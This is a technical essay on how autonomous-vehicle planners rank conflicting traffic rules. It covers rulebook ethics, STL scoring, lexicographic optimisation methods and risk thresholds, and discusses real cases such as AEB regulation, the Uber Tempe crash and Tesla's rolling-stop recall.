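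In the experiment, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at up to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and lowered its speed at impact. When the rulebook ranked fault first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

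The car chose the more severe crash because someone else would be to blame for it. The obvious objection is that this protects the company rather than the people in both vehicles. A strict ranking makes the problem worse, since the car would accept any crash that is someone else's fault, however severe, to avoid even the slightest scrape that would be its own fault.

One argument against swerving is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and swerving would move the crash onto her. People also seem to care about who creates a danger. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated scene in which several pedestrians walk up close to a car. The default rulebook ranked an evasive manoeuvre that restored the clearance higher, but most human judges wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest that responsibility affects the ranking people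 want. But nobody was hit in that comparison, so it is weak evidence that people would accept a more violent collision.

Ranking fault above harm to people would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement to give human life the highest priority. A manufacturer could rank harm to people first and fault second, which fits the paper's view that human safety belongs at the top. But two collisions rarely involve exactly equal harm, so fault would almost never affect the choice unless the harm rule grouped impacts into broad bands. I expect most of the disagreement would then be about how wide to make the bands.

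### Who should set the order

In 2019, nuTonomy's production rulebooks for driverless operation in a limited area had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. They thought the priorities that concern safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers, and that manufacturers could settle the rest.

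Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, the paper behind the "ethical goal functions" that the IET discussed. They want government bodies to define these functions with input from citizens and stakeholders, vary them by region and revise them over time. They also doubt that a car could learn the right priorities from examples alone, because dangerous situations are rare in any training set and a system trained that way could not justify its choices after a crash.

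A goal function could use either weights or ranks. Ranks are easier to debate publicly, because a citizens' panel can argue about whether clearance matters more than the solid line but would struggle to say whether a second over the line is worth 10 seconds or 40. The panel would still have to debate numerical thresholds.

A published ranking is also more useful than a manufacturer's description of one. Aptiv's marketing page *Structured AI and Rulebooks* offers the approach as a guide for regulators and says it puts "safety and comfort" above all else, but the 2019 paper by the company's own researchers puts comfort at the bottom.

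### Whether one order fits every road

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared an expert ranking of driving rules with ordinary judgement. Sixty-five experienced drivers watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scene in two ways, and chose the more reasonable driving in each pair. They gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. On pairs where it ranked one video above the other, the rulebook agreed with the crowd 78.9 per cent of the time, slightly less than the median participant, who agreed with the crowd on 84.1 per cent of pairs.

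However, the scenes were simple. They had sunny weather, no bicycles and no traffic lights, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. It was also not always clear from the videos whether a collision had happened. The result is encouraging for routine questions of driving etiquette but provides little evidence about emergencies.

Chang and colleagues used the same judgements to ask whether the order should change with the scene. They collected 19 rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. One fixed order agreed with the crowd on 80.9 per cent of pairs. When an algorithm chose a separate order for each scene, agreement rose to about 85 or 86 per cent.

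Some of that rise was inevitable, because the algorithm searched for the order that best matched the crowd's answers in each scene. The safety-critical group was fixed at the top, which left four other groups and 24 possible orders. The result shows that people's priorities vary, but not that a car could pick the right order on a road it has never seen. Chang and colleagues call learning such preferences from data a non-trivial challenge.

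Their hand-written examples are more convincing. An ambulance on duty may need to rank progress above keeping to its side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. A developer can write these conditions down, and a regulator can read them. But each added condition gives the manufacturer more room to rank the rules to its own advantage, and the car has to recognise which condition applies.

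For the van, writing an exception into the rule, as the Highway Code does, may be simpler than changing the rule's rank. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke in which the rule against crossing a solid line includes an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. Halder and colleagues object that listing every such exception in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. The ranking can settle the cases that the written exceptions don't cover.

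### When the rulebook has no preference

A car at the van has to do something even if its rulebook ranks neither squeezing past nor crossing above the other. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps a merit, because they think good specifications specify little, and they expect developers to fill them until every rule is ranked against the others. Wongpiromsarn points out that this is always possible, and that the best choice under the completed order is also optimal under the original rulebook. But there is usually more than one way to complete the order. Squeezing past and crossing are both optimal under the obstacle rulebook, so one manufacturer could build a car that squeezes past and another a car that crosses, and both would comply.

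Researchers differ in how they choose between trajectories when the ranking of rules leaves the choice undecided. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts all the rules into ranked classes. If the highest-ranked class violated is the same for both trajectories, the one whose worst violation in that class is smaller ranks higher. Helou and colleagues found that their rulebook did not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, and used a small decision tree, trained on the crowd's answers, to decide them.

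In most of those 118 pairs, the choice was whether to pass closer to a vehicle on the left or on the right, and it hardly matters who makes that choice or how. It matters more when the choice is between passing 30 centimetres from a van door and crossing a solid line by 70 centimetres, because people outside the car bear the risk either way. A rulebook at least makes it possible to find such gaps before the car is on the road, and an approval authority could ask the manufacturer to list them and explain how its software fills each one.

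## Computing a trajectory under ranked rules

A planner can use ranked rules to compare two trajectories, but it has to find those trajectories first. A car behind a broken-down van could choose from infinitely many paths and speeds, and it has a fraction of a second to pick one before the scene changes. To search that quickly, the software must express each rule as a number it can compute from a trajectory, and it must respect the ranking without comparing every possible pair of trajectories.

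### Turning a traffic rule into a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. For example, the rule against crossing a solid line can be written as G(d ≥ 0). Here d is the distance from the car's left side to the line, positive while the car is inside its lane and negative once it is over the line, and G means "at every moment of the trajectory".

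The STL robustness score measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. For this rule, it is the smallest value d reaches. The lane in the example is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so a car that waits in the middle of its lane has 85 centimetres to spare on the left and scores 0.85. Squeezing past the van with the wheels against the line scores 0, and crossing by 70 centimetres scores −0.7. A planner that minimises violations counts positive scores as 0 and reverses the sign of negative ones, so the three options have violation scores of 0, 0 and 0.7.

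Longer formulas need only a few more operations. The score for "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, the score for "A or B" is the larger, and "not A" reverses the sign of A's score. The operator F, "at some moment", takes the largest value over time, which suits a requirement such as getting past the van before the plan ends. Engineers can combine these operations into conditional rules, such as one by Halder and colleagues that requires the car to move aside and slow down whenever an ambulance is close.

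The standard score depends only on a trajectory's worst moment. If one trajectory crosses the line by 70 centimetres and returns as soon as it has passed the van, and another crosses by 70 centimetres and stays there, both score −0.7, so the line rule does not favour returning to the lane. Scores that measure only duration can fail too. In one of Halder and colleagues' simulations, a car using such a score left the road to let an ambulance through and never returned.

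At each moment, their remedy adds the size of the violation to the fraction of the planning period for which it will continue, multiplied by a weight, and then uses the largest total. This reintroduces a weight, but only to trade off a violation's size against its length within a single rule. Other researchers average over time instead, which works for simple rules but misleads for compound ones. If a formula joins two requirements, one violated by 100 and the other satisfied by 0.1, one averaging method gives a score of about −50, which understates the violation.

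### One rule at a time

The most direct way to plan with a ranking is the preemptive method. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The planner first finds the lowest achievable collision cost, which at the van is zero. It adds that value as a constraint and finds the most progress possible without a collision. It then constrains progress to that maximum as well and chooses the remaining trajectory that crosses the line least.

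Optimising the rules one at a time, from the highest rank down, follows the definition of a lexicographic order exactly, but it needs a separate optimisation for every rule, and each has more constraints than the one before. Like any strict order without thresholds, it is also oversensitive, because a difference of 0.001 on the top rule outweighs any difference on the rules below.

Halder and colleagues would use a ranking only when an ordinary planner has failed to find a trajectory that satisfies every rule and any attempt to repair its result has also failed. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks a rule on purpose, they want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. German law requires something similar when an autonomous vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic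 rule. At the van, the car can wait while a person decides, but at a busy junction only an automated check would be fast enough.

### Packing the ranking into one number

As an alternative to the preemptive method, Halder and colleagues round each violation to a whole number and combine these numbers into one score. Suppose there are two rules, and five bits store each violation as a level from 0 to 31. The planner multiplies the level of the more important rule by 32 and adds the level of the other.

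A trajectory with violations of 3 and 17 then scores 3 × 32 + 17 = 113, and one with violations of 4 and 0 scores 4 × 32 + 0 = 128. The planner picks the trajectory with the lower score, accepting a large violation of the lesser rule to avoid one extra level of violation of the greater. The greater rule always takes priority because each level of its violation adds 32, while the lesser rule can add at most 31. In binary, the scores are 00011 10001 and 00100 00000, with the first five digits for the greater rule and the last five for the lesser. Multiplying by 32 shifts the digits five places to the left, which is why the method is called bit-shifting.

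With more rules, each rule gets its own group of digits, with enough digits to cover its number of levels. The multipliers are still weights, but the number of levels determines them, so nobody has to tune them. Halder and colleagues prove that the combined score puts trajectories in exactly the same order as the ranking of the rounded violations.

A broken-down vehicle in the lane illustrates the method. Collision gets one digit, progress three and lane keeping two. The best of the five trajectories passes the obstacle and returns to the lane, with levels of 0, 1 and 1 and a score of 5. A trajectory that never leaves the lane makes little progress, has levels of 0, 5 and 0, and scores 20. One that collides scores 48. The car crosses the line because progress ranks above lane keeping, and it would stay in the lane if those two rules were swapped.

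The score changes in steps, so the planner cannot use the score's gradient to find the best trajectory and relies on random sampling instead. It starts from a guess at the steering and acceleration, adds random changes, simulates the resulting trajectories, and moves the guess towards those that scored well. It repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller changes, testing 1,000 trajectories in the first round and 100 in the last, then returns the best trajectory it has tested.

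Random sampling may miss the best trajectory. On 10,000 simplified problems with known answers, the planner's score was on average 0.26 per cent above the optimum. An average gap this small still allows noticeable errors on the lowest-ranked rules, because percentages of a bit-shifted score mostly reflect the top rules. In the two-rule example, violations of 31 and 2 score 994, only 0.2 per cent more than violations of 31 and 0.

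### What rounding changes

Rounding loses information, partly by design. Halder and colleagues point out that exceeding a speed limit by half a kilometre per hour is practically the same as exceeding it by one, and that treating the two alike lets lower-ranked rules affect the choice of trajectory. But rounding can also change that choice in unintended ways.

Suppose the top rule counts time over the line in steps of half a second, and the next rule counts delay. One trajectory spends 1.1 seconds over the line with a delay of 20 seconds, and another spends 1.4 seconds with a delay of 5. Under the exact ranking, the first is better. But rounding puts both times in the step from 1 to 1.5 seconds, so the planner compares the delays and chooses the second, which is an order inversion. If the delays had also fallen into one step, the planner would have treated the two trajectories as equal, which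 is an order relaxation.

Rounding also leaves some of the oversensitivity. Times of 1.49 and 1.51 seconds fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so a difference of 0.02 seconds still outweighs a delay of any length.

Finer steps bring the rounded ranking closer to the exact one. Halder and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random eight-rule problems that were simple enough to solve exactly, and the average excess violation fell as they increased the total number of steps from 8 to 160. In one problem they examined closely, when there were at least 40 steps in total, spreading them evenly across the rules worked better than giving more to the important rules.

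The top level of each rule has no upper limit, which matters most for collisions. In the driving tests, the collision rule had only two levels, collision or no collision. If no trajectory avoids a crash, a crash at walking pace and one at 50 km/h count equally under the collision rule, and the lower rules decide between them. To avoid this, Censi and colleagues proposed scoring collisions by the energy transferred to people. Halder and colleagues note that other levels are possible, and a planner for real roads would need them.

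### How fast it runs

The main test used 12 ranked specifications and 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark suite for motion planners. The specifications included rules on collisions, safe distances, right of way, speed limits, traffic flow, comfort and keeping to a schedule. The preemptive method found no feasible solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods found trajectories of nearly identical quality, but the preemptive method took 4.9 seconds on average and bit-shifting took 0.38 seconds.

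The 51.3 per cent figure reflects how the planner searched. In principle, the preemptive method always has a solution, because a trajectory that is best on the first rule satisfies the constraint for the second optimisation. It failed here because the planner sampled trajectories at random and discarded every sample that missed the frozen values. Another solver, or one that carried the previous trajectory forward, might fail much less often. The comparison shows that the preemptive method works poorly with this kind of solver. The gap in time is partly because the method needs 12 optimisations instead of one.

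Bit-shifting was also too slow for real driving. The simulated car was supposed to replan every 0.2 seconds, but planning took 0.38 seconds on a powerful workstation processor. A simulation can pause until planning finishes, which is impossible in real traffic. The planner also assumed that other road users would keep their current speed, and in one scenario the car had to brake hard when an impatient driver pulled out. Halder and colleagues plan real-world tests.

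### Planning within a tenth of a second

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives up the strict ranking to gain speed. Most of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their software uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. Each plan covers three seconds, and the car makes a new one ten times a second.

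The controller handles conflicts with slacks, which are amounts by which it may relax a rule. For example, the speed rule becomes "speed must not exceed the limit plus s", where s is the slack. The rules are divided into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), and all the rules in a tier share one slack at each step, so the whole plan has 120 slacks. The penalty for each slack is its square times a weight, and the weights fall from 100 million for safety to 1 for efficiency. Going one millimetre past the road-edge margin incurs the same penalty as following another vehicle 10 metres too closely.

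This strongly favours the higher tiers, but a large enough gain in a lower tier can still justify a small violation in a higher one. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a priority bias. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint, which the controller relaxed on about 2.5 per cent of steps.

The median planning time was 28 milliseconds on one workstation core, but hard scenes took up to 5.74 seconds. Limiting the solver to 90 milliseconds reduced the maximum planning time to 104 milliseconds, slightly over the 100 milliseconds available. The solver hit this limit in 11.9 per cent of cases and returned its best attempt so far.

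If the solver runs out of time, its unfinished trajectory may describe motion that no car could perform. In the worst case, the planned position after one step was 15.5 metres from where the chosen steering and acceleration would have taken the car. The controller therefore keeps only the steering and acceleration and recalculates the position from them. The result is physically possible, but recalculating cannot make it comply with rules the solver had not yet satisfied.

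The researchers compared the controller with recorded human driving in 150 simulated scenarios built from Waymo data. On 16 safety and regulatory rules, its average compliance was 0.04 percentage points lower than the human drivers'. The gap was larger on some rules, including 2.9 points for keeping off surfaces where the car should not drive and 2.3 points for speed limits. The controller has no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and crosswalks. The simulator also gave it perfect knowledge of the car's surroundings. The test therefore supports the claim that such a controller is usually fast enough on a workstation, but it is weaker evidence of how safely the controller would drive.

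The software records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, which is an advantage over a single opaque score. If the car crosses the solid line at the van, an engineer can see how far it crossed and which other rules the software relaxed at the time.

### When weights reproduce a ranking

A squared penalty can never enforce a rule exactly if breaking the rule brings a steady gain. Suppose each metre over the line saves b units of delay. With a penalty of w per metre, crossing by s metres changes the objective by (w − b)s, so any w larger than b keeps the car in its lane. With a squared penalty, the change is ws² − bs, which is lowest at s = b/2w. Doubling w halves the crossing, but no finite w removes it. The Torc controller uses squared penalties because they made the solver more reliable.

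In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), most of the same group, then worked out when weights give the same answer as a ranking. They consider convex problems, in which the average of any two possible trajectories is also possible and breaks each rule by no more than the average of their violations. The set of best compromises then has no dents where a weighted sum could miss solutions.

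Their condition is geometric. Each achievable outcome is a point on a plot with one axis for the violation of each tier and one for performance, such as keeping to the desired speed. The weights set the tilt of a flat surface, which moves up from below the outcomes until it touches one. The weights reproduce the ranking if and only if the surface touches the outcome that the ranking prefers. If it also touches other outcomes, the weighted sum treats them all as equally good.

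One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. A planner chooses x and y, each between 0 and 10, and gains 2 for each unit of x and 1 for each unit of y. The top rule is that x + y must not exceed 8, and the second is that x must not exceed 3. Applying the rules in order gives x = 3 and y = 5. If linear penalties replace the ranking, raising y by one unit from there gains 1 but incurs a penalty equal to the top rule's weight. Exchanging a unit of y for a unit of x also gains 1, with a penalty equal to the second rule's weight. The ranked answer is therefore optimal whenever both weights are at least 1, so the top rule's weight doesn't have to be larger than the second's.

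Engineers usually assume that weights such as 1,000 for safety, 100 for law and 10 for comfort will preserve the ranking of the rules. When Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights from driving logs, the weights for the tiers were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scenario. In some cases comfort needed a weight of about 89 rather than the conventional 10. Comfort is the lowest tier of rules, but it still ranks above keeping to the desired speed, and a small weight lets speed override it.

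However, the guarantee rarely lasts. No single set of weights remained valid throughout a drive, and the median set stayed valid for one sampling interval, so weights certified for one decision were typically no longer certified for the next. Confirming that the weights still work requires solving the ranked problem again, which they were supposed to make unnecessary. The group proposes a monitor that needs less computation and switches to the preemptive method when the pattern of satisfied rules changes, but it detects only some of the cases in which the weights stop being valid.

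Driving isn't a convex problem. A car might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the obstacle. Hajieghrary and colleagues use a convex approximation near the current plan, and their certificate covers only that approximation. Bit-shifting ranks rounded violations whether or not the problem is convex, but its score is hard to optimise quickly.

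### Very small risks

So far, we have assumed that the outcome of each trajectory is certain. In practice the planner has only probabilities, and applying a strict ranking to them leads to odd decisions. Suppose passing the van now carries a collision risk of 1.1 in a million, and waiting ten minutes lowers it to 1.0 in a million. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the car waits, and it would wait an hour for the same reduction.

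The difference is one collision in ten million such decisions. Ten million waits of ten minutes add up to about 190 years of delay. Some people might accept that much delay to prevent a serious crash, but few would accept it to prevent a dented bumper, and a strict ranking sets no limit on the delay in either case.

The planner also cannot reliably distinguish these risks. By ordinary statistical standards, distinguishing 1.0 from 1.1 in a million by simulation would take around 800 million runs of each trajectory. With fewer runs, noise in the estimates would often make the car wait.

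One obvious fix, treating risks as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance of, say, 0.2 in a million, can make the car's ranking of options circular. Suppose the options are a risk of 1.0 in a million with 20 minutes' delay, 1.15 with 10 minutes, and 1.3 with none. The 10-minute delay ranks above the 20-minute one because their risks count as equal and the delay is shorter. No delay ranks above 10 minutes for the same reason. But 1.0 and 1.3 differ by more than the tolerance, so the 20-minute delay ranks above no delay, and every option ranks below another.

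The preemptive method avoids the circle by measuring the tolerance from the lowest risk available. Here that sets a limit of 1.2, so the car picks the quickest option below it, the 10-minute wait. But removing the 20-minute option would change the decision, even though the car doesn't choose that option. The lowest risk would then be 1.15, so the limit would rise to 1.35 and the car would go at once.

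A fixed threshold has neither problem. If any risk up to 1.2 in a million is acceptable, the car waits 10 minutes whether or not the 20-minute option exists. With a threshold of 2 in a million, all three risks are acceptable and the car goes immediately. But with a threshold of 0.5 in a million, all three risks are too high, so the strict ranking applies again and the car waits 20 minutes.

Thresholds for single decisions also need to account for how often the decision arises, because a risk that looks tiny in one encounter with the van may be far too high for a fleet. A car that accepted a risk of 2 in a million 500 times a day would have a collision about every 1,000 days.

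### Choosing what counts as risk

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns a range of possible violations into one number. The risk-aware version of the rule is the amount by which this number exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The priorities between the rules stay the same.

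In the paper's example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a small chance that one of them will step into the road. Slowing down can make this more likely, because people may think the car is giving way. The collision rule scores a collision by the square of the speed at impact. The car has four options.

| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Expected score | Average of worst 1% | Worst case | Other violations |
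|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 | none |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | slight effect on traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lane keeping |

Slowing gently is riskier than keeping speed when risk is measured by the expected score, because it makes a collision ten times as likely. It is less risky when measured by the worst case, because the impact is slower. Keeping speed is again less risky when measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) is the level that the score stays within at a stated probability. At 99 per cent, VaR is zero for all four options because it does not reflect the remaining 1 per cent of outcomes.

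Collision avoidance ranks first in every case, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, but three choices of risk measure and threshold produce very different driving. If the collision rule uses VaR at 99.9 per cent with a threshold of zero, it allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone, and the car keeps its speed. At a stricter level, the car brakes hard or moves over, depending on how much lane deviation is acceptable. If the rule uses the worst case with a threshold between 175 and 225, the car slows gently.

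That last choice would mean accepting an impact at about 48 km/h, which no regulator is likely to approve. But the mathematics allows it, so a manufacturer could publish a sound ranking of rules and then defeat its purpose by setting a threshold that tolerates too much risk. A regulator that wants to know what a car will do needs the risk measures and thresholds as well as the order of the rules.

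The example also leaves out oncoming traffic, so moving over looks free of collision risk. In the real crash that inspired it, a Tesla in Romania hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

The paper proves that risk-aware rules still form a rulebook, so preferences cannot be circular. It also proves that if an alternative has a lower excess risk on one rule, the chosen trajectory does better on some other rule that is not lower in priority, in at least some situations that could occur. This requires only that the risk measure never rates a larger violation as less risky, which is true of all the measures above.

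A drawback of thresholds is that all trajectories within every threshold count as equally optimal. With a threshold of 2 in a million, the rules would rank collision risks of 0.1 and 1.9 in a million equally, even if the safer trajectory were no worse in any other respect. A designer could fix this by adding the collision rule a second time, at the bottom of the rulebook with a threshold of zero. The second copy would break ties in favour of safety without making the car wait ten minutes for a negligible gain.

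### Searching with a guarantee

A policy here is a set of numbers that determines how the car drives. The planner must still find the best policy when it can measure the risk of only one at a time, for instance by simulation. Wongpiromsarn gives an algorithm that can stop at any time and bound how far its answer is from the best one. It requires a known limit on how fast the risk can change as the policy changes.

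Suppose the algorithm only has to choose the speed at which the car passes the van, from 2 to 10 metres per second. The risk threshold is 0.8 in a million, and risk changes by at most 0.2 in a million for each metre per second. The algorithm splits the range in two and measures the risk in the middle of each half. At 8 metres per second the risk is 1.3 in a million. Speeds from 6 to 10 are at most 2 away from 8, so their risks are between 0.9 and 1.7. These are all above the threshold, so the algorithm rejects the upper half. At 4 metres per second the risk is 0.6, so risks in the lower half are between 0.2 and 1.0. Some speeds in this half may exceed the threshold, so the algorithm splits it again.

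Once the algorithm has sorted the speeds by collision risk, or used up the computing time allotted to that rule, it moves on to the next rule with the speeds it has not rejected. If no policy can meet a threshold, it searches for the lowest risk instead. It returns a policy and a certified gap for each rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that these gaps are valid however early the search stops, and that under further assumptions they shrink to zero as computing time increases. Each gap compares the policy with the best one still allowed after the higher-ranked rules are applied, so stopping early on a higher-ranked rule can change which policy counts as best for the rules below it.

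Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge. The merge rules covered collisions, how hard the car behind had to brake, gaps between vehicles, and comfort, all measured by CVaR.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed limit on how fast risk can change is correct. In real traffic, a slightly later merge may mean that another driver brakes instead of giving way, and the risk may jump. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of choices. With 30 choices, halving each range just once gives about a billion regions. This search is therefore better suited to policies with a few adjustable numbers, such as when to merge and how hard to accelerate, than to a full trajectory with its own steering and acceleration at every step.

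## How vehicles on the road have resolved conflicts

Few developers publish how their software ranks its rules, so most of the evidence about vehicles in service comes from their behaviour and from explanations that regulators later required of the companies. The simplest conflict arises in automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. AEB can miss a real hazard or brake for one that isn't there, and reducing one error usually increases the other.

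### Braking for hazards that may not exist

An AEB system estimates how likely a collision is and brakes when the estimate passes a threshold. A shadow under a bridge or a guardrail on a bend can look like an obstacle. If a car meets 1,000 such ambiguous detections for every real emergency and brakes for 1 per cent of them, it brakes needlessly 10 times per emergency. A higher threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent, or one needless braking for every two emergencies, but the car would miss more real hazards. The table extends the example to 100 emergencies, with invented figures for the misses.

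| Over 100 real emergencies | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Needless brakings | 1,000 | 50 |
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 10 |

The higher threshold prevents 950 needless brakings but misses eight more emergencies. It is the better choice only if a missed emergency does less harm, on average, than about 119 needless brakings. Whoever sets the threshold is implicitly judging how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless braking.

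The software can also wait for more evidence, but waiting leaves less distance for braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop. If it starts braking half a second too late, it hits the obstacle at 38 km/h.

Needless braking is most dangerous in heavy vehicles and fast traffic. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023. According to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, the agency had 18 complaints, and some of the trucks had stopped completely in a travel lane. Another Land Line article, *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after its brakes activated for no reason.

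Designers of driver assistance have some reason to prefer missed hazards to false alarms, because an attentive driver may catch a hazard the system misses but is unlikely to prevent a sudden stop caused by a false alarm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a vehicle that nobody is supervising.

### The American braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA tried to set a minimum level of performance with a standard called FMVSS No. 127. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, although they need not avoid contact at those speeds.

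The standard includes two tests for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Passing them is little evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic. A car would have to handle about 6,000 ambiguous detections without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.05 per cent.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued to block the standard in January 2025, and the case is pending. It calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and predicts that cars built to meet it will brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The industry has an interest in a weaker rule, but stopping distances partly support its argument. A car needs roughly 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so it must start braking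 while an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems perform poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), and safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. A delay would postpone some of the standard's benefits, which NHTSA had estimated at a minimum of 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented a year.

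### When the driver disagrees with the car

Software that continuously steers and controls speed can also conflict with the driver supervising it. UN Regulation No 171, in the text UNECE adopted in 2024, gives priority to the driver. The driver must be able to override the system's steering by turning the wheel with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action to resume it. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input overrides the system's speed control, and the system later returns to its current maximum speed.

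The regulation leaves the decision about the broken-down van to the driver. The system may not prompt the driver to confirm a manoeuvre that crosses a line vehicles are forbidden to cross, and it may not change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. A driver who wants to pass the van therefore has to steer around it.

The regulation treats speeding differently. A driver may set a speed above the limit the system has detected on a particular road, and the system must then show a warning. But the manufacturer may not let the driver set a standing offset, such as 10 km/h over every limit.

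All of this assumes that the driver is paying attention. When drivers have looked away for five seconds, the system must tell them to look at the road, and it must strengthen the warning within another three seconds. If they still don't respond, it must begin bringing the car to a safe stop no more than ten seconds after that. A car at 100 km/h could therefore travel 500 metres without anyone watching the road before it began to stop.

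Giving the driver priority can also turn a driver's mistake into a crash. In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. NHTSA is also investigating (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

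A driver may press the accelerator fully to escape danger or because they have mistaken it for the brake. If the car always accelerates in response, some of those mistakes will be disastrous, but if it sometimes overrides the pedal, a false alarm could leave a driver unable to move out of the way of a lorry. A manufacturer could limit acceleration towards a detected obstacle, but the limit would need its own threshold and would also produce false alarms.

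### Waiting for certainty in Tempe

The false-alarm problem had already contributed to a death in March 2018, when an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path.

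About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The company relied on the safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

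The repeated reclassification was a perception and prediction failure, whereas the one-second delay was an explicit decision to brake later so that there would be fewer false alarms. When the delay began, the car could no longer have stopped in time, but braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed. Uber later removed the delay and left the factory system switched on.

### Tesla at stop signs and red lights

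Tesla deliberately let its Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system despite its name, roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), although traffic law requires a full stop. The software did so only on slower roads, with good visibility and no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature.

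Tesla had in effect written an exception into the stop rule, ranking smooth progress above full compliance when the danger seemed small. This explains the behaviour without any perception error. Many human drivers make the same trade-off, but Tesla created this exception itself, and other road users had no way of knowing about it.

The cause is much less clear in a later investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025 into 2.88 million Teslas after reports that their driving software ran red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a republished Xinhua article, lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

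Some Tesla owners complained that the software misread traffic lights, and others that it failed to stop completely. Misreading a light suggests a perception error. An incomplete stop could also result from a perception error, or from a network that learned to copy impatient drivers. These two causes look the same to an outside observer, and even Tesla's engineers may find them hard to tell apart in an end-to-end network.

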